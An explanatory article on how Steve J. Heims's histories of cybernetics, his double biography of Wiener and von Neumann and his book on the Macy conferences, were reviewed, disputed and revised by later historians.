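# The reception and influence of Steve J. Heims's histories of cybernetics

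## Who was Steve Heims, and what did the two books argue?

Steve Joshua Heims was an American physicist who turned to the history of science during the Vietnam War years and later wrote two books about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948. Heims's first book, *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* (MIT Press, 1980), is a double biography of Wiener and von Neumann, a fellow mathematician who did much to shape the modern computer. The second, *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), covers the Macy conferences, where scientists and social scientists met between 1946 and 1953 to discuss the new field. The 1993 paperback was retitled *Constructing a Social Science for Postwar America*. Heims was early to both subjects. Writing in The New York Review of Books in 2005, the physicist Freeman Dyson counted the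 double biography as the first of three biographies of Wiener. The American Society for Cybernetics, in its *Summary* of the Macy conferences, credits Heims with being the first to treat them as a historical subject.

Heims took a doctorate in physics at Stanford and did research in statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of heat and matter from the averaged motions of very many particles. He also taught at several North American universities, according to the biographical note in the 1989 reissue of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), for which Heims wrote the introduction. In the preface to *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), he explains that he changed career because he wanted a wider view of where the sciences had gone since the Second World War. He looked into what people in anthropology, biology, psychology and mathematics were doing, and resolved to treat science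 as something people do as well as a body of knowledge. He then came across the published proceedings of the Macy conferences, which had involved so many disciplines that a history of the meetings seemed a good way to focus his inquiry. There were too many participants for a first attempt, so he wrote a book about two of them, Wiener and John von Neumann, before writing the history he had originally planned, *The Cybernetics Group*.

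Wiener took the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman. Its central idea is feedback, which means using the difference between a system's result and its goal to correct what the system does next. A steersman does this when he sees that the bow has swung left of the course, turns the rudder to bring it back, and then keeps checking and correcting. Engineers had already built this loop into servomechanisms, machines such as self-guided torpedoes that correct their own motion. People in other fields became interested because the same loop seemed to describe a hand reaching for a cup or a body keeping its temperature steady. Warren McCulloch, the neuropsychiatrist who chaired the Macy conferences, recalled in his *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences* that the meetings began chiefly because Wiener and his friends had shown how to apply feedback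 to regulation and goal-directed activity of every kind, "from steam engines to human societies".

### How Wiener and von Neumann parted

Wiener (1894–1964) taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. During the war he and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on an antiaircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned him against military work. When a research scientist on a controlled-missile project at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers, Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his refusal in January 1947 as an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels*. In it he grants that scholars by custom give information to anyone who seriously asks for it, but argues that the bombing of the two cities had shown that this may not be an innocent act. He writes that the scientists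 who built the bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He saw no use for guided missiles except to kill foreign civilians, and thought they gave Americans no protection. He added that he did not expect to publish future work "which may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

Wiener knew that his refusal was largely symbolic. The paper belonged to the government, the company could ask for it there, and he called his own protest *pro forma*. He wanted to raise the moral question with other scientists so that they could decide for themselves how to answer any similar request.

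By contrast, von Neumann (1903–1957), who grew up in Budapest, worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and continued his weapons work after the war. Andersen, in *Their contrasting selves on opposite sides* (1981), describes him as the Air Force's principal adviser and an influential member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons production.

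The two men had been friends, and they grew apart gradually. Early in 1945 they were planning a postwar centre that would combine engineering with neurology. When von Neumann started building a computer at Princeton in 1946, Wiener recommended Bigelow to run the hardware. That November, two months before the *Atlantic* letter appeared, von Neumann sent Wiener a long, friendly letter about the brain and how one might study it. According to Dyson, the practical difference between them was that von Neumann would accept government money for his research and Wiener would not. They saw little of each other after that, though their mutual respect lasted.

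### The double biography

Von Neumann and Wiener were friends with overlapping gifts who responded to the bomb in opposite ways, and Heims wanted to know how each response was related to the man who gave it. He explained why in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1982, replying to the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had objected to how the book connected mathematics with everything else. Heims thought far too little had been written relating a mathematician's or theoretical physicist's scientific style to social conditions and personal motives. Ideas in mathematics and physics are traditionally treated as unrelated to the circumstances or character of the people who had them, and Heims called so complete a separation "artificial and naive". His motive was also political, because people in 1982 were still pressing for a faster nuclear arms race, as von Neumann had done, and he thought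 it particularly important to understand what drove them.

Much of the book is ordinary historical work. Heims searched archives, where he found von Neumann's letter of November 1946, and he spent three chapters and part of a fourth explaining the two men's mathematics to lay readers. He also examined social setting, including why the Budapest middle class of the early twentieth century had produced so many outstanding scientists. He described von Neumann's high school and what it did for his career, but concluded that schools could not be the main explanation.

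Von Neumann's axioms show the more unusual part of the method most clearly. To axiomatise a subject is to write down a few assumptions and derive everything else from them by logic alone, as von Neumann did for set theory and quantum mechanics. Where this succeeds, the results no longer depend on anybody's judgment or on the circumstances of the day. In Andersen's summary, Heims saw behind this work a lifelong drive for certainty, an effort to deny any standing to contingency and change. Because politics and ethics consist almost entirely of contingency and change, someone with such a drive will tend to want fixed positions in them, along with institutions strong enough to act on those positions. On this reading, von Neumann's ideological rigidity and his attraction to bureaucratic power were "of a piece" with his mathematics, and his wish to shut out contingency was a main reason for his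 contribution to the arms race.

Heims told Peierls that such connections were more like the facets of a face in a Cubist painting than like causes. If so, the axioms did not produce the politics. Both belong to one person, and the biographer sets them side by side in the hope that each will help explain the other. This claim is milder than "certainty in mathematics leads to hawkishness", and harder to test. If the link were causal, one would expect to find it in other mathematicians with a taste for axioms, but a facet of one man's character need not appear in anyone else. The claim also has no bearing on whether a theorem is true. Heims quoted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who thought that values and style in science had influenced "not what has been found, but what has been looked for".

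Heims made a similar link between Wiener's science and values in his 1989 introduction to Wiener's book. The second law of thermodynamics describes a universe running down towards uniform disorder. Wiener drew an ethic from this by analogy. He held that people swim upstream against the disorder, and that their main obligation is to set up "arbitrary enclaves of order", knowing that these will not last. Heims traced this outlook, with its language of heroic struggle, to existentialism as much as to physics. He then openly extended the analogy himself, using the work of the chemist Ilya Prigogine and his co-workers, who had argued that systems far from equilibrium can spontaneously form complex, stable patterns. Heims suggested that this made keeping order in the world look less like a fight against nature and more like a joint effort with it. He called the shift subtle but thought it could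 make large differences.

He was open about his opinions in the double biography as well. The preface calls the book a "double-biographical essay", a form that left room for the thoughts the two lives prompted in him. In a second letter to The New York Review of Books, in September 2005, he defended this openness as a protection against hidden bias, because readers who can see what the author thinks are free to disagree. In the same letter he played down the contrast between the two men. He wrote that only their attitudes to the arms race after Hiroshima could plausibly pass for a struggle between black and white, and that most of the other themes led him to similarities or minor differences. Both men spoke up against the anti-Communist witch hunts of the McCarthy years, and chapter ten is mainly about their common interest in biology. This is Heims's own description, written to defend the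 book twenty-five years after publication, but readers can check the chapters he cites.

### *The Cybernetics Group*

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation hosted ten conferences from 1946 to 1953, all but one in New York, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"*. The American Society for Cybernetics lists a core group of twenty-one at the first, on 8 and 9 March 1946. McCulloch chaired it. Wiener, von Neumann and Bigelow attended, as did Walter Pitts, McCulloch's young collaborator on mathematical models of nerve cells. The group also included the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, the psychologists Kurt Lewin and Molly Harrower, the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and only one philosopher, F. S. C. Northrop. Von Neumann spoke first, on the state of digital computers, and Wiener spoke on self-regulating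 machines. Bateson told the group that the social sciences needed sounder theory, and asked whether a computer could learn, or learn to learn. The word "cybernetics" was not yet in use. The meetings had changing titles about feedback and "circular causal systems" until the sixth, in March 1949, when Heinz von Foerster, a newcomer daunted by the length of the current title, proposed Wiener's word.

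Von Foerster also became editor of the proceedings, which the conferences had not published before then. The first five meetings were by all accounts the liveliest of the ten, but few records of them survive. Mead took notes in a private shorthand that nobody else can read, an early attempt at recording yielded fragments, and McCulloch wrote up the first three meetings from memory after the third. The American Philosophical Society holds a 27-page document from the first meeting, *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1* (1946), among McCulloch's papers.

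A historian of those years therefore depends heavily on what people remembered. One of Heims's first steps was to contact as many participants as he could, although most had died by the time the book appeared. Some of what they told him is not in the official record. The geneticist Max Delbrück, whom von Neumann had picked out as a likely member, came to the fifth conference in 1948 and never returned. He told Heims in the 1960s that the meeting had been "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". His account is useful because the regular attendees had warmer memories, but he was speaking more than a decade later, and the American Society for Cybernetics acknowledges that his displeasure may have grown by then.

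In the preface to *The Cybernetics Group*, Heims describes a failed first attempt at the book. He had read the participants' publications as contributions to "progress" in their various disciplines, and he could not turn the material into a coherent account. Worse, much of the social science did not convince him as science. He thought some of it had only a thin scientific veneer, which was apparently enough to make it acceptable. He put the manuscript away for a few years. When he returned to it, historians and sociologists of science had begun to ask different questions, and he now looked at whole fields and the elite groups within them. Members of such a group share assumptions about what is worth studying, and these assumptions influence which projects get funded and which papers get published. Heims therefore treated conversation as evidence, since who persuaded whom in a hotel meeting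 room could matter more than a published result, and he organised the book around dialogue among researchers.

He also concentrated on the psychologists, anthropologists, sociologists and psychiatrists, mostly leaving out the engineers, biologists and mathematicians. He had practised none of those four disciplines, and he warned readers that he was writing as an outsider and would pass over technical detail. He began with a chapter on the Cold War because he thought the political conditions of the time affected the scientific work.

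Heims argued that the conferences helped shape American social science after the war. Another account from the American Society for Cybernetics describes his aim more strongly, as portraying the group as the "progenitors" of that social science. The summary issued with Heims's book extends the claim to the paradigms behind artificial intelligence and cognitive science, the study of the mind as a processor of information. In his 1989 introduction to Wiener, Heims had written that American sociologists, anthropologists and psychologists were trying harder than ever to be seen as scientific and readily borrowed the engineers' vocabulary.

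The early meetings are some evidence that cybernetics influenced social scientists. At Lazarsfeld's suggestion, Bateson organised a separate gathering in September 1946 where social scientists could hear Wiener and von Neumann and discuss how their ideas might be used. Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton, two sociologists who later drew on ideas about systems, both attended. But neither came to any of the ten main conferences, and no economist or political scientist did either, even though Wiener and von Neumann had recommended their theories to those fields. Attendance is weak evidence of influence anyway, since Parsons and Merton could have found the same ideas in print. In the 1989 introduction, Heims cautiously described cybernetics as one of the influences on fields such as anthropology, psychiatry and economics, and said it had since mingled with many others.

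## What did reviewers praise, and what did they attack?

When the double biography came out, readers who wanted to know about von Neumann depended largely on people who had worked with him. The mathematician Marshall Stone (1983) gave the book a five-page review in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. For further reading on von Neumann, he listed a memorial essay and a memoir by Stanislaw Ulam and a history of computing by Herman Goldstine, both friends and colleagues of von Neumann. On Wiener, he listed an encyclopedia article by Pesi Masani, a mathematician who had collaborated with Wiener and was expanding the article into a book. Heims's book was a political history, and some of the two men's surviving colleagues reviewed it. Mikkelsen (1981) reviewed it for the philosophy journal *Auslegung*.

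### Moral bias

Robert Andersen reviewed the book for *Physics Today* in September 1981. He had been an editor at the Hastings Center, an ethics research institute, and was writing a book about the atomic scientists. He found Heims's book more insightful than *Lawrence and Oppenheimer*, an earlier book about two physicists, and thought any serious attempt to assess scientific genius in the nuclear age would have to start from it. He also said Heims portrayed the two men "without the biases of scientific reverence and political disdain", and he ended the review "Highly recommended".

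Andersen's complaints were about the writing. He said Heims had "a pedestrian pen and a cloying raised-consciousness" (period slang for newly awakened political awareness) and too often underlined the obvious. He found the book "inert, albeit important" when it should have been a brilliant study. Andersen felt that Heims was lecturing him, even though he needed no persuading about the arms race. In the same review, he contrasted Wiener's "humanist critique" of nuclear weapons with von Neumann's "cavalier incitement".

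John McCarthy (1980), the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", needed persuading, and he thought Heims had hardly tried. His review survives in two versions among computer files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. The earlier one, dated 24 October 1980, covers Heims together with Morris Kline's *Mathematics: The Loss of Certainty*. By 19 December McCarthy had a version laid out as four pages. Neither names a newspaper or journal, so the review is best described as a draft.

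McCarthy wrote that Heims "has a thesis and presents the lives of two mathematicians as an illustration". As McCarthy understood it, the thesis was that Wiener had been moral and von Neumann immoral about the uses of science, in industry as well as in war. Heims had then interpreted their families, early work and private lives as leading up to the positions they took after 1945. McCarthy objected to the "loaded adjectives and other unfairness", and wrote that Heims "often assumes what he has undertaken to prove".

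McCarthy gave two examples. Heims had attributed President Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb solely to a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union, and had called President Eisenhower's "atoms for peace" proposals, which promoted civilian nuclear energy, a "benign veneer". McCarthy said Heims offered no argument for either claim. He also pointed out that the book's series of photographs ends with two of deformed Japanese babies.

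Both examples affect how a reader will judge von Neumann, who helped build the first bombs and later sat on the Atomic Energy Commission. If Truman wanted only to frighten Moscow, and civilian nuclear energy was only a cover, then von Neumann served a bad cause twice. A reader who thinks Truman also wanted to end the war quickly will judge him less harshly. Historians had been debating Truman's motives since the 1960s, so Heims had plenty of arguments to draw on and good reason to present some of them.

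McCarthy explained von Neumann's hawkishness as a response to events, whereas Heims had looked for its roots in von Neumann himself. In McCarthy's account, Soviet expansion after the war alarmed von Neumann, who therefore wanted a strong American military, including the hydrogen bomb. McCarthy gave this explanation in one sentence and did not argue for it either, though he had only four pages to review two books.

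Heims had no published review to answer. The closest he came to a reply was his later remark that stating his opinions openly protected readers from hidden bias. This is a fair defence of his adjectives, since readers can discount them if they know the author's politics. It does not support his claim about Truman, because knowing that Heims opposed the arms race does not help readers decide whether he was right about August 1945.

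McCarthy also regretted that Heims had not tried to evaluate the later influence of either man's work. He thought neither cybernetics nor von Neumann's general theory of automata had done as well as Alan Turing's approach, proposed in about 1950, of studying mental processes by programming a computer to carry them out rather than building machines that physically imitated the brain. McCarthy was hardly neutral, because Turing's approach was also his own. The neural networks behind today's AI systems are programs, as he would have wanted, but they borrow loosely from the structure of the brain, so his ranking now looks much less secure than it did in 1980.

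He closed by comparing the book to the curate's egg, a reference to a Victorian cartoon in which a timid clergyman is served a bad egg at his bishop's table and insists that parts of it are excellent.

### Linking ideas to character

Rudolf Peierls, who had been at Los Alamos with von Neumann during the war, reviewed the double biography in February 1982 under the title *Odd Couple*. He objected to Heims's "inclination to see connections" between von Neumann's abstract ideas about knowledge and practical matters, and to a similar habit with Wiener's mathematics. In May, The New York Review of Books printed Heims's answer as *Scientists and Life*, with a reply from Peierls. Heims defended the search for such connections in general terms, with his comparison to a Cubist portrait and his quotation from Oppenheimer.

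Peierls's reply in The New York Review of Books shows that he and Heims disagreed less about the principle than Heims had supposed. Peierls accepted Oppenheimer's point that science is bound up with other human experience, and thought the connections well worth discussing "where they can be identified". But he said they were hard to find, and that Heims had jumped to conclusions in a "facile way". He found some of the conclusions superficial or plain wrong, and could not understand others. He wanted an author to argue for every conclusion, and at least make it plausible if it couldn't be proved.

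Heims's letter did not meet that standard. He explained why a biographer should look for links between a mathematician's ideas and his life, but he never gave the evidence for any link in the book. The Cubist comparison did not help, because it left a critic little to test. Peierls did not identify in his reply the conclusions he thought plain wrong. Neither man mentioned the link Andersen had singled out, between von Neumann's axioms and his politics. They argued in detail only about schools and scarcity, because Heims had accused Peierls of misrepresenting him on both.

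One suggestion was that the teaching at a particular high school helped explain why so many outstanding scientists of the early twentieth century came from middle-class Jewish families in Budapest. In Peierls's account, Heims rejected this because there were many schools of the same type elsewhere, presumably without the same results. Peierls answered that what mattered was the quality of the teacher or principal, not the type of school. Heims complained that Peierls had left out the word "primarily", since the book says only that the schools could not be "primarily" responsible. Peierls thought the word made no difference to his argument.

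Peierls was right that comparing types of school cannot rule out an exceptional teacher, however much credit Heims meant to give the schools. But the Budapest scientists did not all go to the same school, a weakness in Peierls's suggestion that neither man raised. Von Neumann attended the Lutheran gymnasium and the physicist Edward Teller attended the Minta. One gifted teacher could explain some of the group at most, and Heims could have used this to defend his conclusion.

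The quarrel about scarcity concerned game theory, which von Neumann developed with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Heims had written that their theory of economic behaviour rests "on the traditional assumption of scarcity of resources". Peierls took him to mean that resources are not really scarce. Heims protested that he had quoted the writer Walter Weisskopf on two levels of meaning in the "scarcity principle", that Peierls had quoted only enough to show one of them, and that the interesting part was how the two interact. He did not say in his letter what the two levels were. Peierls reread the passage and reported that he still could not tell them apart, or see why the theory should need one more than the other. His second objection mattered more than whether he had quoted Heims fairly, because Heims was making a claim about what game theory assumes and gave no reason in his letter to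 believe it.

Heims had a better answer to the charge that he was "opposed to science in general". He had criticised the belief that scientific knowledge is absolutely true, and he pointed out that an opponent of science would hardly have written three affectionate chapters explaining mathematics. Peierls replied that scientists claim only a measure of truth, but that to deny there is truth in science "is surely one way of being opposed to science". In his letter, Heims had questioned a faith in absolute truth, which by Peierls's own account scientists do not hold, but he had not denied that there is truth in science.

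Heims was less careful about Peierls's motives. He suggested that Peierls might want to exempt von Neumann from scrutiny, and concluded that it was disappointing that Peierls seemed more concerned with defending von Neumann's memory than with the issues. Peierls replied that he strongly opposed von Neumann's views on many questions, and had objected only to scrutiny that seemed to him biased and unclear in its reasoning. Heims had inferred Peierls's motives from his intellectual position, the same habit Peierls had criticised in the book.

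Heims had printed Peierls's snapshot of a group of quantum theorists without crediting him, and apologised. Peierls said he took no offence and had mentioned the picture only as an example of irrelevance, because Oppenheimer, Wolfgang Pauli and I. I. Rabi had no obvious connection with von Neumann or Wiener. Peierls overlooked Oppenheimer's links to von Neumann. Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos while von Neumann worked there, and later ran the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann was a professor.

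### The black-and-white contrast and the letter of 1946

Freeman Dyson, another of von Neumann's colleagues at the Institute, reviewed the double biography for *Technology Review* in 1981. He reprinted part of that review in *The New York Review of Books* in July 2005, while reviewing *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, a new biography of Wiener. Dyson wrote that the book would have done much to explain the central moral problem of the time if Heims had kept to the background and let the two men speak for themselves. Instead, in his view, Heims "stands at the front of the stage", so that readers can hardly hear the people he is writing about.

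This complaint about manner is close to Andersen's. In the 2005 review, Dyson also complained about substance. He wrote that Heims had turned the two lives into "a simple struggle between black and white", with von Neumann as the "evil genius" who used science for war and Wiener as his good counterpart who used it for peace.

Heims replied in September in a letter to The New York Review of Books. The letter misquotes Dyson as calling von Neumann the evil genius "in the service of peace". Dyson had used the words "in the service of" twice, first about war and then about peace, and someone copying the passage probably skipped from one to the other. The mistake doesn't affect Heims's argument. Heims answered the complaint about his manner by pointing out that his preface had called the book an essay. That explains why he appears in the book, but it doesn't answer Dyson's complaint that he drowned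 out von Neumann and Wiener.

Heims said that Dyson had described a different book. He thought Dyson was implying that he had not even acknowledged the friendship, when the book was "replete with passages" showing it.

The most specific point in dispute was von Neumann's letter to Wiener of November 1946. Dyson praised Masani's 1990 biography of Wiener for finding and reproducing many documents "that the other biographers have missed", and in the next sentence he introduced this letter as "one particularly illuminating document". He did not say outright that Heims had missed it, but few readers would take the two sentences any other way. Heims replied that he had found the letter in the archives, described its content and significance, and quoted parts of it on pages 203 to 205 of his book. No answer from Dyson appears beneath Heims's reply. If Heims's page reference is correct, Dyson's implication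 is false. Masani printed the whole letter ten years after Heims's book quoted parts of it.

Dyson also wrote that the letter showed "how far Heims diverged from the truth" in making Wiener and von Neumann polar opposites, since they shared a passionate interest in biology. But the letter is about the brain and how to study it, and von Neumann wrote it two months before Wiener publicly refused to help with missiles. Their shared interest in the brain was compatible with disagreement about building weapons. Heims had also devoted most of a chapter to their common interest in biology.

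McCarthy, who disliked the book, thought its thesis was that one man was moral and the other immoral. Andersen, who admired it, wrote of "antipodal positions" and complained that Heims had not used each life to illuminate the other, even though the two men were alike in many ways. McCarthy, Andersen and Dyson disagreed about the book's merits, but all three remembered it chiefly for the contrast between the men. The similarities are probably there, as Heims insisted, but he does not seem to have emphasized them enough for his readers to notice.

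Dyson errs in the opposite direction in his own account of the rift. He attributed it to government money, but Wiener objected to what the money paid for, and Dyson himself had described Wiener's outrage over Hiroshima earlier in the same review.

He was also ungenerous about Heims's treatment of the mathematics. He judged Masani's biography the best of the three from a scholarly point of view, and the only one to portray Wiener as a working mathematician. He did not mention the chapters in which Heims explained Wiener's results at length to lay readers, perhaps because he felt that this fell short of showing a mathematician at work.

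### Reviews of *The Cybernetics Group*

Reviewers in several fields wrote about Heims's second book. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (1992), in *Trusting the Material*, discussed it over five pages of *History of the Human Sciences*. Geoffrey Tweedale (1992) reviewed it for *The British Journal for the History of Science*, and Peter Ostwald (1992) for the *Bulletin of the History of Medicine*. *Steve Joshua Heims*, a Monoskop page by dusan (2017), also lists a 1992 review in *New Scientist* by R. V. Jones, a physicist who had worked in British wartime scientific intelligence, and a 2001 review by Carlos Martínez-Vela. The list shows that the book received wide attention, but not whether reviewers approved of it. The phrase "engaging story" on the same page comes from the publisher's description.

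In its online summary of the Macy conferences, the American Society for Cybernetics credits Heims with first treating them as history. It calls his research "massive" and his work "impressive", but complains that he "doesn't bother to give a uniformly detailed historical account of the conferences".

The society's difficulty shows in its attempt to list who attended each meeting. It relies on Heims's research for the invited guests and considers that list definitive. It had no such record for the core group, so it started with the members at the first conference and added or removed names wherever Heims or another author happened to mention that somebody had joined, dropped out or stayed away. It warns that the result may be incomplete. It used the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's breakdown of the topics discussed because no other was available.

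Some of this unevenness was deliberate, since Heims chose to follow the conversations among the social scientists. Such a book can explain who influenced whom without recording everything that happened at the fourth meeting. As the society acknowledges, the limited sources also contributed, because no proceedings were published for the first five conferences. Proceedings were published for the last five, so missing records cannot explain gaps in his treatment of those.

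The society also took much of its timeline, including the guest list it calls definitive, from the book it is judging. Its agreement with Heims about who attended therefore does not independently confirm that he was right.

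## What did later historians keep, correct or replace?

Later historians added evidence independent of Heims's work. Peter Galison read the wartime files on Wiener's antiaircraft predictor, and Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman talked to Wiener's daughters. Andrew Pickering studied cybernetics in Britain, Ronald Kline traced American cybernetics into the 1970s, and Claus Pias republished the conference transcripts. Bernard Geoghegan, who worked from anthropologists' letters and unpublished papers, thinks Heims often portrayed scholars in the human sciences as too passive.

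### The antiaircraft predictor

In "The Ontology of the Enemy" (1994), Galison, a historian of physics at Harvard, argued that cybernetics took its picture of human beings from a weapon. His evidence was Wiener's letters and reports, along with notes by officials who watched the work. A reader's commentary on the essay, Hypothesis' *109 Matching Annotations* (2022), reproduces many of these documents. Najafi and Galison (2003) go through the technical problem step by step in an interview also titled *The Ontology of the Enemy*.

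An antiaircraft shell took up to 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so a gunner had to aim ahead of the plane. If he assumed it would fly straight and the pilot swerved, he would miss. Radar could track the plane but could not show what the pilot intended to do next. Wiener and Bigelow therefore treated pilot and aircraft as a single machine. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, gunners did not need to know whether the pilot, the design or the wind was causing the motion in order to hit it.

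Wiener and Bigelow likened the pilot to a servomechanism. They thought a plane's path was irregular because the pilot was trying to force a sluggish aircraft through a manoeuvre and, like a servomechanism, reacted more strongly the further he fell short. The comparison was also convenient, because they could not remove the human element from the problem and so needed to describe people and equipment in the same terms. They understood the equipment much better than they understood psychology.

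To imitate a pilot under stress, they had people chase a fast-moving target across a laboratory wall, using a control stick with a deliberate lag. One person's fluctuations were little help in predicting another's, but each person's later performance closely resembled his earlier one. The predictor therefore began with no data and built up its statistics from the plane it was tracking.

Wiener defined the best prediction as the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. If ten planes follow the same path up to a certain moment and then separate, the best prediction for two seconds later is the point whose squared distances from the ten planes add up to the smallest total. That point is the average of their positions. The definition also helps explain why long forecasts are hard. If five planes turn left and five turn right, the average lies in the empty air between the two groups, which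 move farther apart every second.

George Stibitz, a computing pioneer, saw the predictor demonstrated on 1 July 1942. The visitors found its behaviour "positively uncanny" when it predicted one second ahead, and Warren Weaver, who oversaw the research, threatened to bring a hacksaw next time and look for hidden wires in the table legs. The predictor could look at most two seconds ahead. A bomber flying at 100 metres per second covers 200 metres in that time, but two kilometres in 20 seconds. Galison's *How Technology Changes Our Concept of the Self* (2018) gave the necessary lead as only seven or eight seconds, still well beyond the machine's limit.

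Wiener concluded that the method could work only with data from tens or hundreds of flights, and that processing the data would tie up the country's computing facilities. He wasn't sure what had gone wrong. The tracking might have been poor, and the machine had only ten seconds of usable flight data, but he mainly blamed the enemy's freedom to manoeuvre while the shell was in the air. In The New York Review of Books, Dyson gives the kinder explanation that the army could not wait for Wiener's hardware and chose a simpler system from Bell Laboratories. He adds that neither design was accurate enough until 1944, when shells got radar-controlled fuses and no longer needed a direct hit. Dyson may be right about the army's hurry, but Wiener's conclusion suggests that waiting would not have helped.

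Wiener kept the model after he gave up on the weapon. A gunner also has delays, one between deciding to turn the gun and giving the command, and another between moving the controls and the gun turning. Wiener could analyse these delays as he had analysed the pilot's, so he could treat the gunner as a servomechanism too. In 1943 he, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth applied the idea to purpose in general. They called an act purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, a final state in which the thing that acts reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. By this definition, a homing torpedo is literally trying to hit a ship.

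The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition covered almost anything, including a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve and a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by. Wiener and Rosenblueth answered that a weighted roulette wheel is passive, whereas the predictor is active and uses the history of the pilot's actions. This distinction separates the torpedo from the brick, but the phrase "may be interpreted" still leaves the observer to decide what counts as a goal, as Taylor had complained.

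Müller (2008), in *Zur Geschichte der Kybernetik*, disagrees with Galison about the 1943 paper. Galison links it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied outward behaviour and left mental states aside, while Müller reads it as an implicit attack on the behaviourism of its day. The paper uses the phrase "uniform behavioristic analysis", which supports Galison's use of the label. But in the 2003 interview, Galison described Wiener as expanding behaviourism to cover intention, which critics said behaviourism could not explain. This is fairly close to Müller's view.

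### Does the weapon spoil the dissenter?

Heims portrays Wiener chiefly as the man who refused military work after Hiroshima. Galison writes mostly about the early 1940s, when Wiener was sorry that he had failed to "produce something to kill a few of the enemy". Heims's portrait does not require Wiener to have been a pacifist in those years, and Galison also covers the later change. He quotes a letter in which Wiener, after the bomb, reported "an acute attack of conscience" and thought of giving up science. Galison did not present his essay as a rebuttal of Heims. He argued with the theorists Jean-François Lyotard and Donna Haraway, who he thought had underrated how closely cybernetics was bound to weapons and control.

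Heims traced Wiener's picture of a struggle against disorder to thermodynamics and existentialism, whereas Galison traced it to the air war. In Galison's account, Wiener eventually treated nature itself as an opponent, though a passive one that could not bluff or change its tactics. Wiener called this opponent the Augustinian devil, and called an enemy who cheats the Manichean devil.

Galison's evidence is strongest for the step from pilots to living things in general, because Stibitz heard Wiener compare the predictor to a living organism on the day of the demonstration. It is weaker for the step to nature, because a mathematician who took the second law of thermodynamics seriously could have arrived at the same picture without working on a gun.

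Galison's essay also raises a problem for Heims's method. Heims used von Neumann's axioms to interpret his character. By the same reasoning, Wiener's habit of describing people as self-correcting machines should reveal something about Wiener, but it fits poorly with the humane critic of the double biography. Hayles, who had reviewed *The Cybernetics Group*, took up this problem in a chapter on Wiener that Schultz (1999) posted to the mailing list Nettime. She cites Galison on the killing machines and finds a tension everywhere in Wiener's writing between humanistic values and the cybernetic viewpoint. She still presents him as a dissenter, but a less consistent one than Heims does.

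### The family's version

In *Dark Hero of the Information Age* (2005), Conway and Siegelman investigated why Wiener was so often miserable. They had free access to his private papers and the family records through his daughters, Barbara and Peggy, and interviewed many people who had known him. According to Dyson's review in The New York Review of Books, Conway and Siegelman cite Heims frequently but do not accept his judgments uncritically. Dyson does not say which of those judgments they rejected.

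Conway and Siegelman's book centres on Wiener's break with McCulloch in 1951. The two men had planned to work with a group of younger colleagues to study how feedback theory applied to living nerves and brains. In Conway and Siegelman's account, Wiener's wife, Margaret, was jealous of the group and told him, falsely, that its members had seduced their daughter Barbara while she was staying at McCulloch's house. Wiener didn't check the story before writing to the president of MIT to cut all ties with McCulloch's team, and McCulloch never learned why.

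This matters for the history Heims wrote because McCulloch chaired the Macy conferences and the break came two years before the last of them. If Conway and Siegelman are right, a family quarrel did much to end the alliance between cybernetics and biology, and no study of politics or scientific style would have uncovered it. The break is not in doubt, but the explanation for it rests on Rosenblueth's word alone. He told the story about ten years later to several people, including Jerome Lettvin, a member of McCulloch's group. Dyson found the case against Margaret persuasive but thought Rosenblueth might possibly have had reasons to invent the story.

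Wiener's niece, Hope Franklin O'Neill, objected to the book in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in September 2005, directly above Heims's reply to Dyson. O'Neill had been Peggy's classmate and had spent much time in the Wiener household. She remembered her aunt Margaret as a hard-working immigrant, a generous host and the most stable member of a gifted but unusual family, and denied that she was scheming, crazy or "quasi-Nazi". Dyson had praised the authors for interviewing most of the surviving witnesses, but O'Neill wrote that they had never contacted her or Wiener's two other nieces, and that they quoted too few of his distinguished younger colleagues.

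Her letter weakens the claim to thoroughness more than the story of 1951. She conceded that she could not know everything her cousins had been through, and a visiting niece is unlikely to have heard a private accusation made at a dinner in Mexico. She also did not mention the book's detail, repeated by Dyson, that Margaret displayed two copies of *Mein Kampf* in her bedroom. But she was right that the authors relied heavily on interviews with people who had suffered in the quarrel.

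### Britain, and the years after the conferences

Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) focuses on a different group, British cyberneticians such as the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, the management theorist Stafford Beer and the inventor Gordon Pask. He argued that they saw the brain primarily as an organ for acting in the world. Much of his evidence comes from the machines they built, such as Walter's "tortoises", small wheeled robots that steered towards a light and around obstacles. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* also briefly contrasts the artificial intelligence of the 1950s, which modelled a brain that manipulates symbols, with the work of the cyberneticians, who imagined one "geared into the world via feedback loops".

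Little of this contradicts Heims, who asked what a group of American social scientists did with cybernetics. The two histories even overlap, since Bateson is important in both and Ashby and Walter both attended Macy conferences. Müller adds that von Foerster brought Ashby and Pask to his laboratory in Illinois, and that the British were more inclined to experiment with analogue machines. But Pickering's work makes it harder to treat the Macy group as the whole of cybernetics. A collection edited by Hui (2023) has a chapter by Pickering on Britain and a separate one on Poland.

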